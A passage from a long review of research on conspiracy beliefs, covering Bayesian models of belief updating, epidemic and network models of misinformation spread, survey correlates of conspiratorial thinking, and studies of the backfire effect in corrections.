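People's prior beliefs affected how they read the evidence in roughly the way the rule requires, but many individuals did not follow it. The participants also had no stake in the answer. The experiment shows that people can polarise for good reasons, but not how often they do so over questions they care about.

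### Changing a side assumption to save a belief

Evidence rarely counts against one belief alone. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and observers soon found the planet, Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist.

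Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses both cases to introduce auxiliary hypotheses, the side assumptions that connect a central belief to what people observe. When an observation rules out the combination of a central belief and a side assumption, a Bayesian reasoner divides the blame between them. If h is the central belief, a the side assumption and d the observation, then in the simplest case:

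P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] ÷ [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that NASA faked the moon landings. No insider has leaked proof of a fake, and how much this should lower the person's confidence depends partly on a side assumption about how likely such a leak would be by now. If they think a leak was 50 percent likely, their confidence should fall only to 82 percent. Someone who started at 50 percent, with the same view about leaks, should fall to 33 percent. But if the first person came to think that a leak was 90 percent likely, the same lack of leaks should bring them down to 47 percent. It may therefore be more useful to discuss how hard it is for thousands of people to keep a secret than to repeat that no proof has come out.

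Trust in a source is a side assumption too. Suppose Maya gives the plot a 70 percent chance, like Nadia and Tom, but thinks the report's authors are equally likely to be independent or to deny anything. Their denial lowers her confidence in the plot to 56 percent and raises her suspicion that they would deny anything from 50 to 73 percent. If the same authors issue another denial, her confidence in the plot falls only to 54 percent. A sceptic who had given the plot a 10 percent chance would hardly change their opinion of the authors, because they expected honest authors to deny the plot.

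An assistant that keeps citing the same agency to someone like Maya will soon have little effect on her beliefs. Evidence from a source she already trusts, or evidence she can check herself, would influence her more.

Each new side assumption lowers the probability that the whole explanation is true. Gershman gives the example of Holocaust deniers, who have to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. If they say that the missing people emigrated, they have to explain why immigration statistics do not show it, and if they say that someone falsified the statistics, they have to explain why. Five assumptions that are each 80 percent likely, given the ones before, have only a 33 percent chance of all being true. Gershman thinks it can be rational to accept a conspiracy theory if it predicts the evidence well enough to make up for this lower probability. He leaves open whether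 people reason this way.

### Beliefs about election fraud

The psychologists Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, Matt Jones and Tor Wager tested a model of this kind on a real dispute. According to Dartmouth's *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems* (2023), they surveyed more than 1,600 Americans on 4 November 2020, while six key states were still counting votes in the presidential election. Participants said who they wanted to win and how strongly, who they thought would win without fraud, and how likely fraud was to affect the result. The researchers then showed each participant a randomly chosen map on which either Joe Biden or Donald Trump had won, and asked about fraud again.

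Democrats and Republicans both believed more in fraud when the map showed their candidate losing, and less when it showed him winning. The effect was larger the more strongly people wanted their candidate to win. The researchers could predict these changes, which look like motivated reasoning, with a Bayesian model that contained no information about what anyone wanted. It used only three beliefs: how likely fraud was, who would win the true vote, and which side any fraud would help. The model fitted the data better than alternatives in which people believe what they want to believe.

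Voters can come to suspect election fraud after a loss without any wishful thinking. Suppose a voter is 90 percent sure that their candidate has more votes, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of fraud big enough to reverse that. Before the result, this implies a 10 percent chance that the candidate is really behind and a 9 percent chance that the candidate is ahead but will lose because of fraud. If the candidate loses, the two explanations are almost equally likely, so the voter should now think there is a 47 percent chance that fraud decided the election. A voter who has the same opinion about how common fraud is, but gave the candidate only a 10 percent chance of being ahead, should put it at about 1 percent.

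About a third of the participants blamed an imagined loss almost entirely on fraud. Wager concludes that people trying to correct such a belief should address the beliefs that support it, such as the conviction that most voters preferred the losing candidate.

The study does not rule out bias among the participants. Voters on each side tended to think that their own candidate was ahead and that any cheating would come from their opponents. They could have learned this from their neighbours and the news they followed, or believed it because it was pleasant to believe. The model takes these beliefs as given and shows that the last step of the reasoning can be sound, while any bias came earlier.

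### Belief as an infection

Epidemiologists often divide a population into people who are susceptible to a disease, people who are infected and can pass it on, and people who have recovered and can no longer catch or spread it. William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the classic version of this model in 1927. To apply it to a false claim, a modeller treats people who believe and repeat the claim as infected, and people who have stopped as recovered.

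Let S, I and R be the shares of the population in the three groups. The transmission rate, β, measures how quickly infected people pass the claim on, and the recovery rate, γ, measures how quickly they stop. Each day the groups change roughly as follows:

- S falls by β × S × I.
- I rises by β × S × I and falls by γ × I.
- R rises by γ × I.

Suppose each believer convinces 0.3 people a day while almost everybody is still susceptible (β = 0.3), and stays active for ten days on average (γ = 0.1). Each believer then convinces three people on average, and this figure, β divided by γ, is the reproduction number. If two thirds of the population are immune, only one of those three people can still catch the claim, so the number of believers stops growing. If nobody is immune at the start, about 94 percent of the population will believe the claim at some point.

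The model shows where one could intervene. A platform can lower the transmission rate by making posts harder to forward, and debunking can raise the recovery rate. If people stopped believing twice as quickly, the reproduction number would fall to 1.5, and only a third of the population would need to be immune to stop the spread. Prebunking, which aims to make people immune before they encounter the claim, comes from this way of thinking. Even a small effect on each person can matter, because lowering the reproduction number from 1.1 to 0.9 makes the claim die out instead of spreading.

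Epidemic models can reasonably leave out what an infected person thinks of the virus, but when they are applied to beliefs, this omits the content of the message and people's reasons for accepting it. The equations are the same for true and false claims, so someone who refused to believe the Watergate story in 1972 would count as immune. Someone also counts as recovered whether they saw through the claim, lost interest in it or adopted a worse one.

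The results also depend on why people stop repeating something. In 1964 the statisticians Daryl Daley and David Kendall published a model of rumours in which people lose interest when they try to tell someone who has already heard. A rumour in this model doesn't have to pass a threshold to take off, whereas disease equations would predict that a weak rumour dies out at once. About 20 percent of the population never hear the rumour in Daley and Kendall's model.

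The comparison with disease entered official language during the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2020 the World Health Organization warned of an "infodemic", a flood of information, some accurate and some not. In their 2021 article *Autopsy of a metaphor*, the communication researchers Felix Simon and Chico Camargo argue that information does not spread like a virus, that the "infodemic" metaphor lumps together several kinds of social behaviour, and that the evidence for the phenomenon it describes is patchy. If every share is counted as an infection, a person who forwards a post because they believe it is counted the same as someone who forwards it to make fun of it or to ask a friend whether it is true.

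Despite these criticisms, the equations may work well for predicting how many people will see a post next week. They are less useful to an assistant talking to one person, because they contain nothing about what that person has heard, whom they trust or what would change their mind.

A false claim could spread along an epidemic curve even if people sensibly accepted it from their friends, so such a curve does not show that people adopt beliefs without thinking.

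### Reasoners in a network

Some models combine individual reasoning with social spread. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) simulate groups of 2 to 20 scientists who choose between two treatments. The scientists all know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but they are not sure of this. Each scientist uses whichever treatment they think is better and shares the results honestly with the others. Since they already know how well A works, they learn only from trials of B.

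If the scientists treat all results alike and update by Bayes' rule, they always end up agreeing, usually on B and sometimes on A. O'Connor and Weatherall then add the assumption that a scientist trusts a colleague's data less the further the colleague's opinion is from their own. If a scientist, Jill, is not sure that a colleague's result is genuine, she works out what she would believe if it were and if it were not, then averages the two, weighted by how far she trusts the colleague.

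In one example, a scientist who is 60 percent sure that B is better than A tries B ten times and succeeds seven times. Her confidence rises to 88 percent. A colleague who began at 30 percent sees the same results but trusts them less, and rises only to 45 percent. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 30 percentage points to 43, so the colleague will trust her next results even less. If the gap gets wide enough, he will ignore her data completely, and as long as he thinks A is better, he will never try B himself.

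Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 50 percent of the simulations ended with a permanent split, 40 percent with everybody favouring B and 10 percent with everybody favouring A. They warn against taking the exact figures seriously, because these depend on the settings they chose. A more stable pattern was that more scientists ended up wrong when trust fell more quickly with disagreement. The outcome was generally worse still when scientists treated an opponent's results as a reason to believe the opposite.

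False beliefs persist in the model even though nobody lies, has a motive to believe anything or makes a mistake in arithmetic. They persist because people use a rule of thumb that makes sense for each of them. If a colleague seems wrong about something you think you know, you have some reason to doubt their other work. O'Connor and Weatherall compare this with the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which doctors who all want to help patients dismiss each other's research.

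The model leaves out dishonest sources, so telling people to trust everyone equally would not be a good remedy. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research committee that spread misleading results about smoking, and readers who discounted its work were right to do so. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results repeatedly differ from those of most other sources, rather than sources that disagree with one's own opinion. They also suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence, since its views would be closer to each side's than the two sides' views are to each other.

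*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor 2018) extends the model to several unrelated questions at once. In the extended model, people trust those who agree with them across all the questions, and the simulated population divides into factions with matching sets of beliefs. Two beliefs can go together even though nothing connects them except who trusts whom. This is one possible explanation of why people who believe one conspiracy theory often believe others, which psychologists usually attribute to a generally suspicious outlook. Weatherall and O'Connor say that their model shows only how such factions could form, and that other causes may contribute.

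### Telling bias from distrust

These models show that a stubborn belief is not enough to prove that someone is biased. Suppose a survey finds that a person put the chance that a plot was real at 70 percent both before and after officials denied it. They may be like Tom, who thinks the officials would deny it either way. Or they may trust the officials as much as Nadia does, but dislike the conclusion and push it aside. The survey would record the same two numbers in both cases. Almost any change in confidence would be rational given some level of trust. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the data cannot show which of two explanations is right.

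Data about who believes what can have the same problem. In *Examining false beliefs about voter fraud*, Pennycook and Rand (2021) surveyed voters three days after news organisations declared Biden the winner in 2020. Most Trump voters in their sample wrongly believed that fraud was widespread and that Trump had won. These beliefs were more common among the Trump voters who knew more about politics and followed the election news more closely. Perhaps knowledgeable people are better at defending what they want to believe, or perhaps they had heard more from trusted sources that were claiming fraud.

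The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks that a "psychological immune system" governs belief change and protects people's sense of themselves. On this theory, people keep even weakly held beliefs because correcting them isn't worth the discomfort of having been wrong, and evidence against a strong conviction can make them hold it more firmly. But distrust can have the same effects in a Bayesian. Tom kept his belief after the denial, and in one version of the example he became surer of it. Researchers therefore can't tell the two explanations apart using only belief scores from before and after a correction.

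One solution is to measure trust in advance. Gershman points out that if researchers know a person's prior, and how likely the person thinks the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, only one updated belief is consistent with Bayes' rule. Researchers could ask people how likely officials would be to deny a real plot and a non-existent one before showing them the report. If someone gives Nadia's answers and stays at 70 percent, distrust cannot explain the failure to update. In experiments of this kind, people have typically used both their priors and the evidence, but given too much weight to one or the other.

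Before Nadia reads the report, she thinks there is a 35.5 percent chance that it will deny the claim, which would lower her confidence to about 20 percent. She thinks there is a 64.5 percent chance that it will confirm the claim, which would raise her confidence to about 98 percent. The average of these results, weighted by their chances, is 70 percent, the same as her confidence now. This equality, called the martingale property, holds for every Bayesian, because anyone who expected to be more confident tomorrow would have reason to be more confident today.

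The same rule applies to Tom, who might say that a denial from guilty officials means nothing but that a confession would convince him. If so, he must think that officials would almost never confess to a plot that did not exist. A denial is then slightly more likely if there was no plot, so it should lower his confidence a little, perhaps from 70 to 69 percent. No amount of distrust can make it rational for his confidence to rise whichever way the report goes. Jern and colleagues call such a rise "inevitable belief reinforcement" and compare it to a gambler becoming surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green.

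The philosopher Kevin Dorst uses the same property to criticise most rational models of polarisation. *Rational Polarization* argues that under standard Bayesian assumptions, people can never rationally polarise in a direction they can predict, whatever their background beliefs and whomever they trust. Yet *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* observes that people's beliefs often do change in predictable ways as they sort themselves into ideological groups. Dorst thinks the standard assumptions are wrong and that rational people can sometimes foresee which way their opinions will go. If he is right, a failed martingale test would be evidence that people aren't reasoning as standard Bayesians, but it wouldn't prove that they are biased.

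Studying people whose hopes and expectations differ would also help. Most voters in the fraud study both wanted and expected their candidate to win, so the two explanations predicted similar answers. A voter who badly wants a candidate to win but expects a heavy defeat doesn't need fraud to explain the loss. If such voters blame fraud anyway, they probably do so because they wanted the candidate to win.

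Researchers can check whether a person's beliefs are consistent with each other. Whatever evidence people have seen and whomever they trust, they cannot rationally assign mutually exclusive explanations probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. *Still very much dead and alive* (Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky, 2026) applied this test to eight earlier studies with 8,590 participants. Participants had rated pairs of incompatible theories, such as that Princess Diana was murdered and that she faked her own death. Miani and colleagues converted the ratings into probabilities and added them up. Among participants with a strong tendency to believe conspiracy theories, 58 percent exceeded 100 percent on at least one pair, compared with 11 percent of the others. Their statistical model estimated the chance of exceeding 100 percent at 3 percent for the least conspiratorial people and 91 percent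 for the most.

The conversion probably makes these figures too high. Some of the studies used a four-point scale on which even mild agreement became a probability of 67 percent. A participant who mildly agreed with both theories, perhaps meaning only that either was possible, therefore had a total of 133 percent and counted as incoherent.

Miani and colleagues avoided this problem in a new experiment that asked 469 Americans for explicit probabilities about invented events, such as the three-day disappearance of a politician's daughter on a skiing trip. When two rival explanations were both conspiracies, people with a stronger conspiratorial outlook more often gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent, and they exceeded it by a wider margin. When both were accidents, such as a fall and an avalanche, outlook made no clear difference. But when people rated a claim and its exact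 opposite, those with a stronger conspiratorial outlook more often gave probabilities that did not add up to 100 percent, even if the claim was about an accident. Miani and colleagues infer that believers generally check their answers less carefully and also favour any explanation that fits their view of the world.

This is good evidence that strong believers are not perfect Bayesians. Hardly anybody is, though, and someone with inconsistent probabilities may still respond to a good argument. The result is a bigger problem for the idea that unusual trust explains everything, because distrust of the authorities could lead a person to think that murder and a faked death are both more likely than an accident, but it cannot explain why they think each is probably true.

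## What surveys show about who believes and why

Psychologists have learned most of what they know about believers from questionnaires. They ask people whether they accept certain conspiracy theories, and about their fears, their trust in others and the way they think, then check which answers are correlated. The results depend a good deal on how the researchers define a believer.

### Counting believers

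*Engaging with conspiracy believers* (Douglas, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) describes how surveys usually measure belief in conspiracy theories. People rate each statement on a fixed list from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some lists name particular theories, such as that NASA faked the moon landings. Others contain general statements, such as that a secret group runs the world. These aim to measure a conspiratorial mindset, a readiness to suspect plots whatever the event.

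Different lists identify somewhat different people as believers. Arnulf, Robinson and Furnham (2022), in *Dispositional and ideological factor correlate of conspiracy thinking and beliefs*, gave 397 people two such measures, and the scores correlated at .58, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. One score therefore accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

Survey estimates of who believes a conspiracy theory depend heavily on how the question is worded. Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022), in *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, polled Americans in May 2021 about QAnon, a movement whose followers think Donald Trump was fighting a secret ring of child traffickers. Six percent called themselves believers in QAnon, but 34 percent agreed that elites in government and Hollywood were running a massive child sex trafficking operation.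 A headline about how many people believe such things could use either figure.

Uscinski and colleagues also asked about a theory that other researchers had made up, in which the US government requires compact fluorescent light bulbs because their light makes people easier to control. As far as anyone knows, the theory never spread among the public, yet 11 percent of Americans agreed with it in 2011 and 12 percent in 2021. In the same month of 2021, 10 percent agreed that Bill Gates was behind the pandemic.

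Some of these people were probably joking or clicking without reading. *The psychological and political correlates of conspiracy theory beliefs* (2022) reports that conspiracy belief is correlated with knowingly sharing false information online, and people who do that may not answer surveys sincerely either. Others tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which is called acquiescence. Seth Hill and Margaret Roberts found in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023) that it raised some estimates by up to half, enough to turn a true 10 percent into 15. But some people may have meant what they said about the light bulbs, since someone who already thinks the government manipulates people could find the theory plausible on first reading.

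Careless answers can also make unrelated measures appear correlated. Suppose 95 percent of a sample answer two unrelated questionnaires honestly, averaging 2 on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 5 percent tick "strongly agree" for every item on both. The two scores will correlate at about .31, as large as many correlations reported in this field. Researchers can guard against this by including questions that catch inattentive people and statements that a believer would reject.

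Another solution is to let people describe a theory they believe and explain why, as Costello and colleagues did in their AI experiments. Faking an answer then takes more effort, and the explanation shows the person's reasons. But because everyone rates a different theory, the answers are little help in estimating how common any one theory is.

People's answers about conspiracy theories are consistent over time. *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories* (2024) surveyed 498 Australians and New Zealanders every month for six months about ten theories. About 91 percent of the variation in their scores was between people, and only 9 percent was within the same person from month to month. Random clicking would not produce such stable scores, but a habit of agreeing with survey statements might.

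### Which traits go with belief

*The Conspiratorial Mind* (Bowes, Costello and Tasimi, 2023), a meta-analysis of 170 studies with 158,473 participants, gives the broadest summary of the correlations. (Costello later led the AI experiments.) The table shows some of its results. The last column converts each correlation into the percentage of people above average in the characteristic who would also be above average in conspiracy belief, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If there were no relationship, the figure would be 50 percent.

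| Characteristic | Correlation with conspiracy belief | Share above average in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing other groups as a threat | .56 | 69% |
| Thinking the world is dangerous | .39 | 63% |
| Paranoia | .34 | 61% |
| Thinking one's own group is great and underrated | .34 | 61% |
| Low trust | .26 | 58% |
| Relying on intuition | .21 | 57% |
| Low score on tests of reflective thinking | .17 | 55% |
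| Feeling a lack of control | .17 | 55% |
| Wanting to be unique | .16 | 55% |
| Disliking open questions | .10 | 53% |
| Low agreeableness | .07 | 52% |

Surveys give some support to the bias-and-contagion view, since believers tend to be more fearful, more intuitive and more inclined to think highly of their own group. But several of the causes psychologists have stressed most matter little. Bowes and colleagues find it surprising that wanting certainty and control correlates so weakly with belief, and suggest that these motives may not drive most conspiracy theorists. Ordinary personality traits such as agreeableness and extraversion hardly matter.

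The largest correlations may partly reflect overlap between the two questionnaires. When the conspiracy theories were about a particular group, such as a minority plotting against the country, the correlation with seeing other groups as a threat rose to .96. But anyone who believes a group is plotting against them already sees it as a threat. The correlation with paranoia may also be too high, since it averaged .36 in published studies and .21 in unpublished ones. A paranoid outlook is different from a clinical disorder, and Douglas and colleagues say there is no reason to think that most believers have such a disorder.

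People who believe one conspiracy theory also tend to believe others, though Douglas and colleagues describe the correlations as only weak to moderate. This tendency is the main evidence for a general conspiratorial mindset. Bowes and colleagues found that paranoia and a sense of danger correlate more strongly with general suspicion of plots, while hostility between groups correlates more strongly with belief in particular theories. That would make sense if frightened people suspect plots in general and their group loyalties then influence whom they blame. But a general mindset could also be an opinion reached by reasoning, since someone who has concluded that the authorities often lie has a reason to take many theories more seriously.

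### Unmet psychological needs

The best-known explanation of these patterns comes from the psychologists Karen Douglas, Robbie Sutton and Aleksandra Cichocka, who argued in 2017 that conspiracy theories attract people with three kinds of unmet need. Epistemic needs are for knowledge and certainty, existential needs are for safety and control, and social needs are for a good image of oneself and one's group. Someone who has lost their job, for instance, might find it comforting to blame a secret deal between powerful people, because that explains the loss and means it was not their fault.

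All three psychologists helped test the account in *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 279 studies with 137,406 participants. The average correlation with conspiracy belief was .14 for epistemic needs and .16 for each of the other two kinds of need. The correlations are real but small, and they varied so much between studies that for about 90 percent of the needs examined, a future study could plausibly find a relationship in either direction.

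A minority of the studies were experiments, in which researchers tried to produce a need, for example by making people feel threatened, and then measured conspiracy belief. The effects were about half as large as the correlations. Threats from the outside world had some of the strongest correlations with conspiracy belief but no significant effect in experiments. No experiment tested needs related to the image of one's group.

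The evidence was weak for some of the more intuitive parts of the account. Low self-esteem had no significant relationship with belief once Biddlestone and colleagues controlled for other needs. The wish to be unique had a correlation of .18 with belief, but this fell to .01 after a correction for studies left unpublished because they found no effect. Biddlestone and colleagues doubt that the true figure is so low, but the result weakens Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio's suggestion that a wish to stand out distorts people's choice of sources.

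Belief was most strongly related to thinking that the world is dangerous, feeling shut out of politics, and feeling that society no longer has shared rules. Lacking control over politics and society also mattered more than lacking control over one's own life. Psychologists classify these as frustrated needs, but they are also opinions about society, and some may be correct. For example, someone whose town has lost its main employer, and whose vote has changed nothing, may be right that people like them have little influence.

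### Groups that spread a feeling of understanding

Researchers who use questionnaires mostly study believers individually. The cognitive scientist Philip Fernbach observed them as a group at the Flat Earth International Conference near Denver, where hundreds of people heard talks on why the Earth is a disc. One speaker explained how an eclipse would look from a flat Earth and from a round one, and people nearby nodded along. When Fernbach later asked some of them whether they could really picture it, they began to realise that they could not. In *Conspiracy Theory as Individual and Group Behavior*, Fernbach and Bogard (2023) call this a "contagious sense of understanding", in which people mistake what others in their group seem to know for their own knowledge.

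This kind of contagion is more believable than the one in the epidemic equations, because people pick up confidence that somebody in the group has the answers. The same process gives most people the feeling that they understand why the Earth is round. Few could argue that it is round without mentioning photographs from space, which flat-Earthers think are fake.

Fernbach had expected flat-Earthers to be closed-minded and angry, but found that they were friendly and prided themselves on checking things. When they disagreed about whether the sun shines for 24 hours in the far north, one flew to Scandinavia and reported that it does, and the community changed its theory to fit. They were less careful with evidence that threatened the main idea. They zoomed in on distant ships with powerful cameras and took a ship's reappearance as proof that the Earth is flat, without asking what they would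 see on a round one. One speaker traced his belief to crying in bed as a child because he could not see how God could love people in so vast a universe.

These observations come from one visitor to one conference, and Fernbach and Bogard call them anecdotal. The child's distress fits the idea of motivated reasoning, while the trip to Scandinavia fits the view of believers as reasoners. Fernbach and Bogard suggest that believers may differ from other people more in their starting assumptions, especially about whom to trust, than in how they reason from them.

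### Distrust, careless thinking and wishful thinking

Surveys find less trust among believers, as expected if believers differ mainly in whom they trust. Bowes and colleagues based their estimate of this relationship on more studies than any other estimate in their analysis. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, is unlikely to explain the finding. Trust questionnaires often ask people to agree that others are trustworthy, so people who agree with everything would appear both trusting and conspiratorial, which would hide the relationship. Trust also predicts how much people change their minds when an AI argues with them.

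The correlation is still modest, at −.26, and it was about the same for trust in government, in institutions and in other people generally. On Levy's account, distrust of official sources should matter most. People who distrust everyone, including their neighbours, probably did not become distrustful by studying the record of an official body such as NASA.

In the 2019 paper *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand tested whether people believe false political news because they don't think carefully enough or because they use their intelligence to defend what they want to believe. They measured reflective thinking with questions such as what a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. If people use their intelligence to defend what they want to believe, more reflective people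 should be better at convincing themselves of false headlines that suit their party. Pennycook and Rand found instead that more reflective people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines favoured their own side.

This suggests that many people believe false things because they do not stop to think. That only partly supports treating them as reasoners, since failing to think is hardly good reasoning. But it is a more hopeful explanation than wishful thinking, because someone who has not thought about a claim has no particular reason to defend it. If a user has never asked why the flag on the moon had a pole along its top edge, an assistant can check for them.

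Roozenbeek and colleagues disagreed in a 2022 paper, which concluded that partisanship and a bias towards one's own side explain susceptibility to misinformation better than analytical thinking does. Laziness also seems an incomplete explanation because Trump voters who knew more about politics were more likely to believe in widespread fraud. Belief in conspiracy theories has a correlation of −.17 with reflective thinking, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

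Believers also overestimate how many people agree with them. In *Overconfidently conspiratorial*, first posted in 2022, Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand found majority support among participants for only 12 percent of the conspiracy theories they asked about, yet believers thought they were in the majority 93 percent of the time. If most people did accept a theory, that would be some reason to take it seriously, so these believers may be responding sensibly to a mistaken idea of what others think. This finding also makes it harder to argue that they enjoy belonging to a small group with secret knowledge. However, the same people overestimated how well they had done on unrelated tests, so their mistake about public opinion may come from general overconfidence as well as from the people they spend time with.

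Much of the evidence for wishful thinking comes from studies in which supporters of two parties judge the same information, and each side usually finds it more convincing when it suits them. In the 2020 paper *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued that this design cannot isolate the effect of motives. Researchers can randomly assign which study people read but not which party they support, and Democrats and Republicans already have different beliefs about the facts. Those beliefs could lead the two sides to judge the information differently even if neither cared about the answer, which is the identification problem again. The criticism doesn't rule out bias, but it means that many of the studies cited as proof of it are weaker than they look.

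### Has belief in conspiracy theories grown?

If false beliefs spread like an epidemic, and social media has made them spread more easily, more people should hold them now than before. Most Americans think this has happened. Uscinski and colleagues cite surveys in which 73 percent said conspiracy theories were "out of control" and 59 percent said people were more likely to believe them than 25 years earlier.

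To check, they repeated 37 questions from American polls between 1966 and 2020, using the same wording, mostly in 2021. Belief had risen significantly for 6 of the theories, fallen for 15 and stayed about the same for 16. The average change was a fall of nearly 4 percentage points.

- The share who thought that the government faked the moon landings rose from 6 percent in 1995 to 10 percent in 2021.
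- The share who thought that more than one person was involved in killing President Kennedy rose from 50 percent in 1966 to 56 percent.
- The share who thought that Martin Luther King's murder was part of a larger conspiracy fell from 59 percent in 1981 to 33 percent.
- The share who thought that Ronald Reagan's campaign made a deal with Iran to delay the release of American hostages fell from 43 percent in 1991 to 12 percent.

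Belief in conspiracy theories about the pandemic did not grow either. In March 2020, 31 percent of Americans agreed that powerful people had purposely created and released the virus, and in May 2021, 29 percent did. Uscinski and colleagues compared belief in conspiracy theories in six European countries between 2016 and 2018. They made 35 comparisons and found one increase, in Holocaust denial in Sweden, which rose from 1 to 3 percent.

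The choice of questions may bias the results towards a decline in belief, because pollsters tend to ask about a theory while it is in the news. Uscinski and colleagues found that belief did fall further when more time had passed between polls. But they also found that newer theories start out with fewer believers than older ones did. Their polls end in 2021, before most people had used an AI chatbot.

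A steady total does not completely rule out contagion, since many infections stay at the same level for years as new cases replace those who recover. But if belief worked like that, individuals would keep gaining and losing it, and *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories* found little of this over six months. The invented theory about light bulbs fits contagion even less well, because the one American in nine who agreed with it had not caught it from another believer.

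### Why correlations cannot settle the cause

Anxious people might turn to conspiracy theories for comfort, but believing that powerful people are plotting against them could also make people anxious. A third factor, such as poverty or living under a corrupt government, could produce both. A survey taken at one time would show the same link between anxiety and belief in all three cases.

In *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024) followed 55,269 New Zealanders over four yearly surveys. People who felt less in control, less accepted or less satisfied with themselves and their lives tended to believe more conspiracy theories throughout. But a change in one person's feelings of this kind only weakly predicted a later change in their beliefs, and a change in beliefs only weakly predicted a later change in these feelings.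 Most of the relationship reflected differences between people, which could come from lasting differences in their circumstances or upbringing.

Sometimes the belief seems to come first. Adamus, Šrol and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations*, surveyed 925 people three times and found that a sense of financial insecurity followed conspiracy belief. Both meta-analyses also discuss a study by Liekefett and colleagues in which conspiracy belief predicted later increases in anxiety. Bowes and colleagues say that anxiety did not predict later belief in that study, while Biddlestone and colleagues cite the study as evidence that anxiety and belief each lead to the other. Either way, conspiracy theories seem to do little to meet the needs that are supposed to explain their appeal.

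Even if a need causes a belief, the believer may still respond to evidence. The fear that makes a new parent suspicious of vaccines may also make them listen closely to anyone who seems knowledgeable. Someone would have to offer the parent good evidence to find out whether it changes their mind.

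## Experiments on correcting and forewarning people without AI

Researchers had been trying to correct false beliefs for years before conversational AI. Some followed the reasoner view and gave people the facts, while others followed the bias-and-contagion view and warned people in advance or tried to change their state of mind. By the time the first AI experiments began, the results seemed to show that arguing anyone out of a conspiracy theory is very hard. The AI researchers wanted to know whether that was true or the earlier arguments had not been good enough.

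### The backfire effect

For about a decade, many people thought that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010) made the idea famous. In autumn 2005, the two political scientists asked 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest to read a mock news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists, which could suggest that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction. Some students' version also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons and no active programme to make them. All the students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had possessed the weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before the invasion.

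Among conservatives, 32 percent of those who read the uncorrected article agreed with the statement, compared with 64 percent of those who read the correction. Among everyone else, the correction lowered agreement from 22 to 13 percent. Nyhan and Reifler called the rise among conservatives a "backfire effect". They suggested that people who argue hard against unwelcome information may end up with more reasons for their belief in mind than they started with.

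They doubted that distrust of the press could explain the result, because people who distrust a source should ignore it. But people might not always do so. Tom, in the earlier example, could become more confident after a denial he distrusted. To react that way here, though, a reader would have to think that journalists were more likely to print this correction if Iraq had the weapons than if it did not, and few people can have believed that.

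The effect was inconsistent from the beginning. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the weapons experiment in spring 2006 with simpler wording, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons existed. A correction about tax cuts did backfire, and the share of conservatives who thought Bush's cuts had increased government revenue rose from 36 to 67 percent. Correcting the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research had no clear effect on liberals, the group most inclined to believe the claim. The samples were also small. Only 33 conservatives took part in the first experiment, so if about half read the correction, five or six people account for the whole rise in belief there.

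Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the effect on a much larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues, including divisive political ones, where backfire seemed most likely, and found that none of the corrections backfired.

Other researchers had proposed a different kind of backfire, in which repeating a myth to deny it makes the myth familiar and therefore more believable. *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, a 2023 replication, did not reproduce this effect. Nyhan and Reifler had measured each belief with one question, but this study used several, because answers to a single question are often unreliable and earlier work had linked them to apparent backfire effects.

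In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) now accepts that backfire is extremely rare and notes that the original article found it in only two of five experiments. Corrections usually make people's beliefs somewhat more accurate. Yet in a 2015 poll, 42 percent of Americans still thought US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan gives three main reasons such beliefs last.

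- Corrections seldom reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 US election, only 3 percent of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.
- Their effects often fade. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the figure had returned to its earlier level.
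- Politicians and media that people trust keep repeating the false claim.

This account fits the reasoner view fairly well, since someone who hears one correction and then dozens of contrary statements from trusted sources has some reason to gradually return to the old belief. It also allows for motivated reasoning. Nyhan describes studies in which people accepted an unwelcome fact but then assigned blame for it in a way that suited their politics, or decided that the source was not credible.

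### Attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs

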